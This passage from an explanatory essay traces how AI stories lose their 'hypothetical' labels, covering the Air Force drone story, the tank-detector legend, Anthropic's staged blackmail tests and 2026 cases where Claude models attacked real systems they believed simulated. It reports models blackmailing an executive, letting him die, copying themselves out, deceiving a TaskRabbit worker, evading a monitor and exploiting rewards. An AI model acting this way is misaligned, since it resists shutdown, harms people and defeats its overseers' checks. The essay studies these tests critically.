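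Full Fact and Channel 4 were more cautious. Full Fact said it could not verify which simulations the Air Force or its partners may have run, but that there was no evidence the incident had occurred as first described. Channel 4, which also had no access to internal documents, concluded that Hamilton's retraction and the Air Force's denial together were "strong evidence" that no such simulation had taken place.

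All three fact-checks depend on Hamilton and Stefanek, and none of the checkers had independent evidence about what goes on at Eglin. This limitation matters less because the only evidence for the simulation was Hamilton's word, which he withdrew.

Some readers still distrusted the denial. The War Zone had asked the test wing about the story and received no answer, and Air Force Times reports that the wing said Hamilton was unavailable for comment. The War Zone also pointed out that a Pentagon press office might not know about "a relatively obscure test at Eglin", especially one that took place entirely on computers. That doubt was reasonable while Stefanek was the only person denying the story, but it is much weaker against Hamilton's own withdrawal, because he commanded a group at Eglin and ran AI testing for the whole service. A sceptic can still suppose that his superiors made him withdraw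 a true story, but no document or witness has emerged to support that.

Other outlets conveyed suspicion through their wording. The Daily Beast wrote that Hamilton was "now backtracking" and put "Now Claims" in its headline. These phrases suggest an organisation changing its story, which was accurate but would fit a correction as well as a cover-up. Improve the News, which sets out rival views of each story, included one in which the Air Force had "tried to blur the lines" and "a very similar hypothetical drone attack did happen", though it is unclear how a hypothetical attack could happen.

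Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had first taken Hamilton to mean a tabletop discussion, told DefenseScoop that some people already didn't trust the US military with AI, and that Hamilton's original statement had confirmed their worst fears. After the retraction, they argued instead that it could have happened. Shanahan wanted the Air Force to invite 20 defense reporters to question Hamilton. Scharre also regretted the Pentagon's habit of putting up a "defensive shield", although he understood why it had done so here. A longer answer from Hamilton might have established where the scenario came from.

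Doctorow accepted the Air Force's denial and went further, calling the story a lie that Hamilton told because it has "a business-model". A drone clever enough to work out that its operator is in the way is frightening, but it is also a powerful weapon. Doctorow therefore saw the story as "criti-hype", the critic Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that makes the thing it criticises sound impressive. This may explain part of the story's appeal, but it is a weak account of Hamilton's motives. Doctorow offers no evidence that Hamilton meant to deceive anyone, and someone selling the technology would probably not have withdrawn the story within days.

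### Could it have happened?

Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible even though nobody had tested it. Shanahan disagreed, saying, "I don't think it could have happened the way it was described." He found it a stretch to regard anything in the thought experiment as "anything other than fictional right now". He also expected the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons, under Directive 3000.09, to catch anything like it.

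They were partly answering different questions. The military's review of a weapon before fielding it is a reason to think that no real drone would reach a battlefield with this fault, but not that a program in a simulator would never show it. Simulated tests are meant to find such faults. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer who studies military AI at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that her first thought was "this is why we test and why we test in a simulation".

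Steve Wright, a professor of aerospace engineering at the University of the West of England, made a point similar to Shanahan's from an engineer's perspective. He told the BBC that designers of aircraft control computers worry both about making the machine do the right thing and about stopping it from doing the wrong thing. To stop it, he said, they always include another computer, programmed by older methods, that can "pull the plug" when the first behaves strangely. This is reassuring about aircraft whose builders follow the practice. But in Hamilton's story the safeguard was the human veto, and the drone attacked it. Whether a conventional backup computer would work better depends on whether the drone could interfere with it.

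Scharre took a middle position. He thought it "a good thought experiment", because trained systems do surprise their makers, and he compared it with documented cases such as the program that paused Tetris to avoid losing. But he said such surprises rarely involve an agent gaining some higher understanding and "turning on its controller". More often the agent takes its directions literally or finds a hack in its reward. The Tetris program could pause the game without understanding what losing was or who had set the rules. Hamilton credited the drone with much more understanding when he said it "started realising" that the operator stood between it and its points.

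Scharre's comparison is the best guide to how much of the story to believe. Real agents have exploited badly chosen rewards many times, so that part rests on observation. The part that made the headlines, in which a drone identifies its human supervisor as an obstacle and plans around a new penalty, did not come from an actual run. Hamilton may have been right that it was plausible, but that does not settle whether he was justified in using it as he did.

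### Retellings after the correction

Most of the larger outlets corrected themselves quickly. According to Low's copy of the Ars Technica report, Vice and The Guardian updated their stories. Jalopnik ran the correction as a separate article, *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*. Willison (2023), a programmer's blog that had quoted the summary on 1 June, has an update in square brackets directly beneath the quoted passage.

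Other corrections were easier to miss. The Irish Times' *AI controlled US military drone reportedly kills operator in test* (2023) included Stefanek's denial in the body, but its headline still reported the killing. The War Zone changed its headline and added the correction near the top. It left most of the original report in place, including an opening sentence about a simulated test and a later passage on the "extremely worrying test" that Hamilton had described, so anyone who copied a paragraph from the middle would repeat the error.

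A few weeks later, Sandboxx complained that people were still posting the story as fact on Twitter, TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, and that the correction had "gone largely ignored". That may well be right, as corrections often fare badly, but Sandboxx gives no figures. Shanahan noticed how quickly the retractions had come this time but still thought "the damage was done". On 30 June, Wood (2023) complained on the defence site War on the Rocks that although the retraction took only a day, critics of autonomous weapons had already used the story. Yet Wood also wrote that "it was only a simulation, and no one was harmed", when the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

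The clearest retelling of the story as fact is Shah's editorial in *Information Matters*, which also includes the paperclips and the room-cleaning AI. It was published on 22 August 2023, eleven weeks after the correction, but doesn't mention it. Shah writes that Hamilton "and his team were experimenting with a drone AI using simulations" at a US military wargame exercise. He quotes Hamilton's words about the communication tower from "Col Hamilton's blogpost", although Robinson and Bridgewater wrote the post.

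Shah also adds details that are not in the society's summary. In his version, the drone has to cross complex terrain full of unknown obstacles, perhaps thousands of miles from its operator, who has to weigh possible civilian casualties and last-minute intelligence from allies. Shah may have meant these details as explanation, but they come in the middle of the narrative, where a reader will take them for part of the exercise. He then says the result is "eerily" similar to Bostrom's paperclip machine, and later suggests that it helps the reader see Bostrom's case. A reader who believes the exercise took place will think an experiment has confirmed a philosopher's prediction, when Shah is in fact comparing two thought experiments.

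The likeliest explanation is that Shah read an early version of the story and never saw the correction.

Other writers needed only a word or two to avoid presenting the story as fact. Stratton and Kehrt write in The War Horse that Hamilton caused a stir when he "talked about the possibility" that a drone could decide to kill its operator. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*, a repost of a magazine-style feature, says that he "seemed to describe" a disturbing simulation.

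Clear examples of the drone story being retold as fact are hard to find from 2024 onwards. No book, speech or paper from those years is a documented case like Shah's editorial, but podcasts, lectures and short videos, where Sandboxx saw the story circulating, are difficult to search. The story may have faded, or people may still be repeating it where nobody keeps a record.

A real event could now be confused with the Air Force story. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone with no link to an operator reportedly killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. But *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) and *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) describe a drone that was attacking propane tanks, as its makers had trained it to do, and hit a wall instead.

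## The tank detector: a question from the audience that became a failed project

The tank detector story is older than the drone story, and people have been repeating it as fact since at least 1992. It has no named researchers, agreed date or correction, whereas the drone story came from a named speaker who withdrew it within days.

In the usual version, the US Army wants a computer that can spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They use half of each set to train a neural network, a program that learns to sort examples by adjusting the strengths of its internal connections. Then they test it on the other half, and it gets every photograph right. The Pentagon runs its own test with new photographs, and the network does no better than guessing. Eventually someone realises that the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy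 days and the empty woods on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

Researchers hold photographs back to check that a network hasn't just memorised the ones it trained on. In the story, the check doesn't help because the held-back photographs were taken in the same weather as the training ones. The method does have this weakness, which is why the story is useful in a lecture.

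### The search for a source

Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* is the fullest investigation of whether any of this happened. Branwen, an independent writer, looked for an original report on and off for more than five years and found only people citing each other. None of the more than twenty versions he collected names a researcher or a laboratory, and any citations end at another fairly recent retelling.

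He lists 13 points on which the versions disagree, including the decade, the country and whether the machine was a neural network. In Katherine Hayles's version (2006), the network has to distinguish real tanks from plywood ones. In Gordon Rugg's (2007), it has to distinguish NATO tanks in the Arizona sun from Warsaw Pact tanks on a grey steppe, and it fails at a demonstration for the military. In a version from a 2002 lecture at Rice University, the military installs the network in unmanned tanks for the 1991 Gulf War, and in tests the tanks do nothing on sunny days and fire wildly on hazy ones.

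People garble true stories too, as they did with the boat in CoastRunners, so contradictions alone don't show that an event never happened. But a reader can resolve the contradictions about the boat by going back to OpenAI's post, whereas earlier versions of the tank story are no more specific than later ones.

Jeff Kaufman, a programmer, reached a similar conclusion in *Detecting Tanks* (2015). He argued that many people would have worked on such a project, yet none had come forward to correct the story. He also distrusted the story because it lets the listener feel cleverer than the experts. Finally, he argued that even the earliest tellers called it a legend, although he estimated that the events would have happened only five to ten years earlier. He withdrew that estimate in 2017, after a reader pointed him to tank-recognition research from the early 1960s.

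### The Army's real tank detector

The engineer Laveen Kanal described that research in a 1991 foreword. In 1962 and 1963 his group at Philco-Ford built a layered network to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. It worked well enough that the Army agency paying for it classified the final reports. The funders then moved the promised money to a different, optical method. In 1964 Kanal and his colleague N. C. Randall published a paper on their approach, and neither that paper nor the foreword mentions a failure.

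Branwen doubts that this system could have learned to detect the weather instead of tanks, while admitting that parts of the 1964 paper are hard to follow. The group processed its photographs to bring out edges, which removes overall brightness, and reduced them to pure black and white. A network that never receives a picture's overall brightness can hardly learn to rely on it. The photographs also seem to show the ground from low altitude in similar light.

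### Fredkin's remark and Minsky's version

The story probably began with a comment by Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist who founded an imaging company in Los Angeles with many military customers. In February 2013 he wrote to Eliezer Yudkowsky that the story "comes from me". He said that about half a century earlier he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where someone presented a "random net" trained to detect tanks in a picture of a field. After the talk, he stood up and said that the picture with the tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the picture without them on a cloudy one. He suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

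This is one man's memory after fifty years, and Fredkin names neither the speaker nor the conference. Even if he remembered every word correctly, he had only judged the weather by eye and offered a guess about what the network was doing. He doesn't say that anyone tested the guess. Branwen thinks Fredkin would have heard if somebody had proved him right, since the field was small and he was well connected, and would have said so.

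Branwen supposes, reasonably, that Fredkin was listening to Kanal and Randall, but the accounts don't fully match. Fredkin remembered a random net that somebody had trained, whereas Kanal wrote that his group set the connection strengths by statistical methods, not step-by-step training. Fredkin may have blurred the difference, or he may have been at somebody else's talk. If so, Branwen's points about edges and black-and-white images don't apply, and nobody knows whether Fredkin guessed right.

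Some people credit the story to Marvin Minsky instead. In *Embarrassing mistakes in perceptron research*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in January 2011, he tells two stories about perceptrons, an early kind of neural network. In one, a friend in Italy had trained a perceptron to tell Bach's chorales from chorales by conservatory students. Minsky looked through the scores and saw that one set had a single whole note in a bottom corner of each page, where the other usually had four quarter notes. He told his friend, who checked and found that the perceptron had been using that corner.

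Then Minsky says that "a similar thing happened" at an American research institution. A perceptron learned to separate pictures of a forest with camouflaged tanks from pictures without them. A few hours later, the researchers discovered that the two rolls of film "had been developed differently", which made one set slightly darker. He tells it as fact, but here he doesn't name a friend or claim any part in the discovery.

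The Bach story is good evidence that early networks made this sort of mistake, because Minsky saw the scores himself. His tank story is much weaker, since by 2011 he could have heard it from almost anyone in the field. Someone who attended MIT recalls Minsky telling a version there in about 1997, but that was still five years after the story appeared in print.

### From "may have" to "had"

In Branwen's reconstruction, somebody in the audience liked Fredkin's point and passed it on, and in the retelling a possible flaw became an actual one. The anecdote lacked details such as how the researchers found the flaw and why some pictures were brighter, so different tellers made up different answers. Kanal's group might have objected, but the Army had classified the group's results.

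No document records when the suggestion began to be told as a result. The first printed version Branwen found is from 1992, and the only trace he found between Fredkin's meeting and 1990 is a man's recollection of hearing the story in 1984, with pigeons instead of a neural network. The change therefore happened at some point in a gap of about thirty years.

The story was complete by the time Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus told it in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992). Hubert, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI, and his brother Stuart wanted to show that a network may not generalise as people do. In their version, the Army commissioned the network, which passed a test on pictures it hadn't seen but failed on a further set, and then "someone noticed" the weather. None of that is in Fredkin's account. They introduce the story as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications"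 (connectionism is another name for neural-network research). Kaufman noticed that a book Hubert Dreyfus published the same year has the story in almost the same words, but without "the legend of".

From then on, some people told the story as fact while others doubted it. In 1994 Fernando Pereira told it on an internet forum about computer risks and asked whether it had happened or was "urban folklore". The same year, Royston Goodacre and two colleagues, drawing on a television programme, presented it in a chemistry review as an excellent example of badly chosen training data.

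Neil Fraser (1998) added much of the detail that people now remember. The Pentagon wants a camera on each tank to warn the crew of threats. The researchers lock half of their 200 photographs in a vault, and the military ends up as the "proud owner" of a multi-million-dollar computer that can tell whether it is sunny. Fraser then writes that the story "might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter", because it illustrates the problem so well. (Branwen, who wants people to stop telling it, disagrees.)

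The version in Linda Null and Julia Lobur's computing textbook, first published in 2003, also has 200 photographs, half of them kept secret, and a government that becomes the "proud owner" of an expensive weather detector. Null and Lobur may have taken these details from Fraser, or all three may have used an older version. But Null and Lobur give no warning like Fraser's, and they say that the US military conducted a project "exactly like the one we just described".

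| Teller | Pictures | Why the brightness differed | How the fault came out | Presented as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fredkin, 2013, recalling the early 1960s | Two | Tanks in sun, empty field under cloud | He suggested it, and nobody is known to have checked | His own memory |
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | "A number" | Tanks in sun, empty woods under cloud | The researchers took more pictures | A legend |
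| Fraser, 1998 | 200 | Tanks under cloud, empty woods in sun | The Pentagon ordered more pictures | Possibly apocryphal |
| Null and Lobur, 2003 | 200 | Tanks under cloud, empty landscape in sun | The Pentagon's suspicion led to more tests | Fact |
| Minsky, 2011 | Two rolls of film | Different developing | The researchers found it within hours | Fact |

The weather in the story differs between the earlier and later versions in the table. In Branwen's collection, the versions from before 1998 that mention the weather put the tanks in sunshine, as Fredkin did. Fraser puts them under cloud, as do most later tellers who contrast tanks with empty landscape. One would expect this if people were copying each other and nobody was checking a report.

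Calling the story a parable at the start may not do much to keep readers from taking it as fact. In 2017 a New York Times article introduced the tank story as a "classic parable" and then stated that the Army had trained a program to tell American tanks from Russian ones with 100 percent accuracy. Yudkowsky handled it better in 2008, writing that he had never tracked down an original source and repeating after the story that it might or might not be fact.

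### Networks that really do learn the background

The tank story probably didn't happen, but networks do learn accidental features of their training data. Thomas Dietterich, the computer scientist who imagined the reckless self-driving car, has described this happening to his own group. They wanted a network to identify 54 classes of insect, and student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day. The network did surprisingly well, but when the researchers checked which parts of the pictures it was using, they found that it was relying on the bubbles instead of the insects. Dietterich was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)".

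A recent documented case involves actual tanks. Since the late 1990s, researchers have tested recognition software on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten kinds of military vehicle, including the Soviet T-62 and T-72 tanks. Networks now score about 99 percent on it. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every image, removing the vehicle and leaving only a thin frame of ground. A network trained and tested on these frames still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 10 percent.

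That figure shows that the ground contains enough information to identify the vehicle. It doesn't show that a network given the whole image ignores the vehicle, because Shaya trained a separate network for each kind of picture, and one that saw only the central square with the vehicle scored 98.5 percent. But earlier researchers found that ordinary networks do rely on the ground. Shaya cites an experiment by Belloni and colleagues in which removing the background cut a trained network's accuracy from 98 to 33 percent, nearly as much as hiding the vehicle did. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) traced part of the effect to how strongly the vehicles stand out from the ground in the radar images. When the experimenters varied that contrast at random, large networks still relied too heavily on the ground.

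Shaya also tested a newer and much larger set, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of surroundings. With the vehicle blanked out, the network was right 63.3 percent of the time, against 2.5 percent for guessing. Shaya then trained networks on images from two simple settings and tested them in three cluttered ones, which is close to what the Pentagon does in the tank story. Accuracy fell from 96.8 percent in the familiar settings to 22.8 percent in the new ones. A network trained on the vehicles alone reached 30.8 percent in the new settings, so training with the background had lowered accuracy there.

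These results bear on a disagreement about how much the tank story should worry people. Branwen argues that a modern network is unlikely to be fooled by overall brightness, because researchers routinely even out the brightness of images and start from networks that have already learned edges and shapes from huge photograph collections. He also thinks biased training data is seldom a serious problem in practice. He is probably right about brightness. But Shaya adjusted the contrast of every image and started from such a network, and it still learned to use the ground. A second network, first trained on about 180,000 radar images, scored even higher with the tanks and other military vehicles missing, at 79.2 percent. Both networks scored 99.1 percent on the whole image, so the usual test did not reveal the difference.

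## Staged tests reported as real events

The blackmail tests of 2025 are better documented than the tank project, whose creators nobody has found. The AI company Anthropic ran the tests, which have published transcripts and exact figures. A real language model wrote the threats, but Anthropic made up everything else, including the company in the scenario, the person threatened and the affair the model threatened to expose.

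### An engineer in May, an executive in June

Anthropic published two studies about a month apart, and later accounts often merge them. The earlier one is in a 120-page safety report from May 2025, the system card for its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as having the same values, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84 percent of runs.

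That figure depends heavily on the set-up. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. Anthropic therefore designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. The 84 percent figure doesn't measure how often Claude would threaten a real engineer who wanted to switch it off. Anthropic described such behaviour as "difficult to elicit", and did not believe that its concerns about the model amounted to a major new risk.

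Another test in the system card is more far-fetched. The model came across evidence that its makers were about to retrain it for the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, and it sent a copy of itself to an outside server. The server and the copy were fictional too, and Anthropic admits to "stretching the limits of plausibility". Willison, the programmer whose blog had quoted the drone story in 2023, wrote that the testers "managed to trick Claude" into attempting the transfer, so his readers could tell that the test was staged.

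Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, released in June, tested 16 models from several companies. Each model played "Alex", an AI agent that reads a fictional company's email and can send messages without human approval. The emails showed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to shut Alex down at 5 p.m. that day and was having an affair. In the main version, Anthropic also gave the model the goal of serving American interests, which conflicted with the company's new direction.

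The researchers used the emails to rule out alternatives, implying that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive and the rest of the board were out of reach, and that any potential successor agreed with him. They also repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, which partly explains those models' high rates. They did not tune the prompts for other companies' models, yet Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Johnson in 96 percent of runs, the same rate as Claude Opus 4.

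The table gives the results for six of the models, as percentages of 100 runs. "Conflict" means the model's goal clashed with the company's, and "threat" means the company was about to replace the model.

| Model | Blackmail (conflict and threat) | Blackmail (threat only) | Leaking secrets (conflict only) | Letting Johnson die (conflict and threat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 | 65 |
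| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 100 | 90 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 | 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 | Left out |

GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80 percent to zero when the researchers removed the clash of goals, so the details of the story mattered. When they removed both the clash and the threat, no model blackmailed anyone.

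The last column comes from a separate scenario in which Johnson is trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen. An automatic alert calls the emergency services, but the model can cancel it. Anthropic excluded any model that cancelled the alert in more than 1 percent of runs when it had no conflict with Johnson, because it judged that such a model had misunderstood the situation. Seven of the remaining ten models cancelled the alert and left him to die in more than half of their runs. Anthropic calls this scenario "extremely contrived" and doesn't think anyone would, or should, set up a current model this way.

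In a note near the top of the study, Anthropic states that all the behaviour took place in controlled simulations, that the names are fictional and that no real people were involved or harmed. These were simulations in a loose sense, since in most of them the "company" was a long piece of text. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use, and wrote that the research "in no way suggested" that models spontaneously blackmail people. It also warned of a "Chekhov's gun" effect, because the prompts put the affair right beside the shutdown and a model that has learned from stories may tend to use whatever the story supplies.

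Anthropic was less careful with some of its other wording. In the June study, it described the engineer from the May test first as "a supervisor" and then as an executive. It also wrote that Claude Opus 4 "blackmailed the user 96% of the time", although Johnson was a character in the emails and nobody was using the system in the ordinary sense. Both slips also appear in press coverage.

### What the retellings dropped

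The first reports, in May 2025, mostly included a label such as "fictional" near the top, but sometimes applied it to the wrong thing. Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* has no label in its headline, which presents Claude's own developers as the victims. The line below mentions a "fabricated affair", which a reader could easily take to mean that the AI had fabricated it. The phrase "fictional company" appears in the second paragraph. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) refers to "fictional emails about its creators", but the emails were about the staff of an invented firm, not Claude's creators at Anthropic. On 23 May, Fortune (2025) wrote that Claude had turned to blackmail "in a fictional test", although only the story inside the test was fictional, as the article's description of a "pretend company"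 makes clear.

A month later, *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators* (Urbain, 2025), a story from the news agency AFP that Fortune ran on 29 June, put the explanation of the test further down. The headline includes the words "stress-testing scenarios", but the second paragraph reports, without mentioning a test, that Claude, "under threat of being unplugged", had "lashed back by blackmailing an engineer". The photo caption does the same. Eight paragraphs later, Urbain explains that such behaviour appears only when researchers deliberately stress-test models with extreme scenarios. The article never mentions that the engineer, the company and the affair were made up. Stress tests can involve real people, so a reader could finish the article believing that somebody at Anthropic had received a threat. "Lashed back" also suggests anger, which the system card does not describe.

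The retelling that departed furthest from its source began with a spoken remark. Daisy McGregor, who leads Anthropic's policy work in the UK, spoke on a panel at the Sydney Dialogue, a technology conference, on 4 December 2025. The organiser's account, The Strategist's *Debating AI armageddon at The Sydney Dialogue* (2025), covers McGregor's views on the chance of catastrophe but doesn't mention blackmail. In a clip from the event that spread on social media in February 2026, McGregor says Claude has "extreme reactions" when told it will be shut down, and refers to the company's published research on blackmail. McGregor answers "Yes" when somebody asks whether Claude was ready to kill someone.

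That answer is a defensible summary of the server-room test, but a viewer can't tell from the clip that "someone" was Kyle Johnson. One widely read post presented the remark as breaking news eight months after Anthropic published the study, though it kept the words "in testing".

NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that Claude "went rogue" under "external simulation pressure" and had been "planning the murder of an engineer who wanted to shut it down". No test matches that description. The engineer comes from a test in the May system card, in which nobody's life was at stake, and the man in the server room was an executive who got there by accident. NDTV's summary and later paragraphs mention fictional emails, but only in connection with the blackmail, not the killing. In the news digest Inshorts, Chaudhary (2026), in *Anthropic exec says Claude threatened to kill engineer*, shortened the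 story to a few sentences with no mention of a test, a simulation or an invented company. Even in the server-room scenario, the model cancels an alert and doesn't threaten to kill anyone.

GB News, a British channel, returned to the story in May 2026. Siddell (2026), in *AI threatened to blackmail human user after turning evil*, opens with an AI system that threatened "its human user". The label appears once, several paragraphs down, in a sentence about how Claude's software "was installed in a fictional company", as if the company had ordered it. Siddell then quotes the threat and calls the whole thing a "peculiar incident". So the word "fictional" does return, but a reader has to notice one adjective and work out that it covers the user, the executive and the wife. (The word "incident" is slippery in more careful hands too: OECD's *Claude AI's Hypothetical Endorsement of Harm Sparks Safety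 Concerns* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, concerns a chat about a hypothetical question.)

The new information in Siddell's article was Anthropic's stated belief that the behaviour originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". GB News's headline presented that belief as a fact about "reading too much sci-fi". If Anthropic is right, invented stories about AI helped to produce a model's real behaviour. Published accounts of staged tests may also influence later models. According to the system card, some of the goals that early versions of Claude Opus 4 stated seemed to come from published transcripts of an earlier experiment in their training data. Siddell also reports that Anthropic has since changed its training, and that its latest models made no blackmail attempts.

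Retelling the test accurately doesn't take much space. In his 2026 speech *AI Safety Forum*, the Australian minister Andrew Charlton introduced it as a "stress test" at a "fictional company", told the story, including the 96 percent figure, and then added that it was "a simulation, deliberately engineered" and that nobody had observed such behaviour in the real world. A listener who missed the first label would have heard the second. Charlton was less accurate about the CoastRunners boat. He said it scored higher than any human player, but OpenAI had reported only that it scored higher on average.

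### Contrived tests and real behaviour

Labelling these tests as staged doesn't settle how much their results are worth. *Lessons from a Chimp*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, makes the fullest case against reading much into them. It argues that the blackmail scenario seems to have been designed to encourage blackmail, so it is weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in a less contrived setting.

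The authors also suspect that much of the alarm comes from the cover story. Suppose researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better, and the model wavers. The authors argue that many shutdown experiments have the same structure, but nobody would call the dessert version a threat to humanity. They compare the model to an actor playing a gangster, whose violence on stage doesn't show how the actor behaves at home.

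Their best example of a misleading retelling is older than the blackmail tests. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 described the model trying to hire a worker on the site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and claiming to be a blind person. People have retold this as an AI thinking of tricking a human by itself. But a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model couldn't. The lie was the model's, though without a published transcript nobody can tell how many hints it had.

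The criticism is right about frequency. The 96 percent rate does not show that most AI agents would blackmail their managers, and Anthropic says as much. The criticism is weaker as an argument that the models were only following a script. Most of them still blackmailed Johnson at least occasionally when Anthropic gave them no goal. In another variation, Anthropic explicitly told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, and it still blackmailed him in 37 percent of runs, down from 96 percent. It is hard to describe that as obedience to a prompt, although the model may still have been continuing the story that the scenario set up.

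*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends artificial tests on other grounds. Its author thinks of a chatbot as a system that simulates a character, the helpful assistant, and wants researchers to map what that character does in every kind of situation, including unlikely ones. On this view, a test should show that a behaviour exists and what triggers it. The author would also like to know how long it takes people to elicit the behaviour, which would give some idea of how likely it is in practice. This is a sensible use of the results, but the post wrongly says that all the models had rates above 80 percent, when only five of the 16 did.

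In *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025), the legal scholar Salib calls the settings simulations and the emails fictional, and admits that the models had few options. But he also writes of "homicide" and of models that "opted to kill Kyle", and his subtitle refers to AI systems letting "their human users" die. He argues that the results are still not reassuring, because "in the real world, scenarios like this arise frequently". Companies do often replace one model with another, but the old model seldom has evidence of an affair, seven minutes to act and nobody else to email. Anthropic added those features to the test to get blackmail instead of a polite request.

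Some coverage makes the opposite mistake, saying that the scenario was fictional but understating what the model did. Digital Watch's *Safety experiments spark debate over Anthropic’s Claude AI model* explains that McGregor was talking about fictional scenarios, then describes the results as "extreme language" and "disturbing text", with no sign of independent planning. It doesn't mention the killing. In one of Anthropic's demonstrations, Claude operated a real computer with a mock email program on it. It found the affair by itself, listed five possible responses with the advantages and drawbacks of each, picked blackmail, wrote the message and clicked "send". Whether or not the model had intentions, "text" is a poor summary of those actions. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests AI models for deception, told Urbain, "We're not making anything up." That is true of the behaviour,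 though testers do invent the people in the scenarios.

One reason for doubt about these tests is that models may recognise them. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. It stated that it was being evaluated in 64.8 percent of 500 runs, and blackmailed Johnson in 6.5 percent of those. It stated that the situation was real in 21.4 percent of the runs, and blackmailed him in 55.1 percent of those. Salib concludes that models would, if anything, behave worse outside the laboratory. This is possible, and Anthropic raises it too, but the researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote instead of assigning these beliefs at random. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its actions.

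This publicity harms the companies that run such tests. A few days after the system card came out, Fortune (2025) asked whether the "inevitable backlash" would discourage other companies from being as open. The Air Force could deny the drone story, but Anthropic had voluntarily published its own results, so it could only ask people to read the surrounding text.

### When the simulation was real

Anthropic reported the reverse confusion on 30 July 2026, when it disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. In tests like these, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to find secret information on a target machine. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but it did because of a configuration error. A fourth case, from January, came to light in August.

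At first Anthropic treated the cases as closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour. The models kept writing that everything they saw was simulated, and Anthropic accepted that they believed this. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation in its alignment assessment of the cases, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

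The investigators reran parts of the most serious case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, and changed the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the outside systems were real had little effect on what the model did, although it mentioned possible harm more readily. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task. An internal research model did check whether its internet connection was real, and concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but in most reruns it continued.

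Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. The testers had invented a target for the exercise, and its name happened to be similar to a real company's. The model recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise anyway and attacked it.

These cases began as staged tests, but they were real incidents for the owners of the systems, who had not agreed to take part. Dismissing them as "only a simulation" would repeat what the models wrote. Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to hide anything or had pursued goals beyond the exercise. It also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The evaluation group METR is investigating independently.

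Some recent cases of a tested model acting on the real internet do not involve this confusion. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the July cases from one the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In October, Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) reported that Claude models had sent a false murder tip to real police and filed visa forms during tests.

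Anthropic also found in a test that an automated monitor, which checks a model's reasoning for sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 case. Because the model repeatedly stated that nothing was real, the monitor did not detect real harm. Anthropic then rebuilt the situation as a true simulation and tested newer models in it. The newer models took harmful actions in roughly 30 percent of runs, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because those statements were correct this time, Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for the real internet.

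## How the label gets lost

Most of the people who dropped a label in the cases so far seem to have meant no harm. Some were shortening a text, and others had probably never seen the label. The earlier and later versions survive, so anyone can check that these changes happened. The reasons are mostly inferred from experiments on other material, such as general-knowledge quizzes, reports of made-up fires and health news. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on how people remember or retell stories about AI.

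### One word at the start

Someone who invents a case in English has to say so only once. After "imagine" or "suppose", the story can continue in the plain present tense with no further sign that it is hypothetical. The hospital in this passage, for example, doesn't exist:

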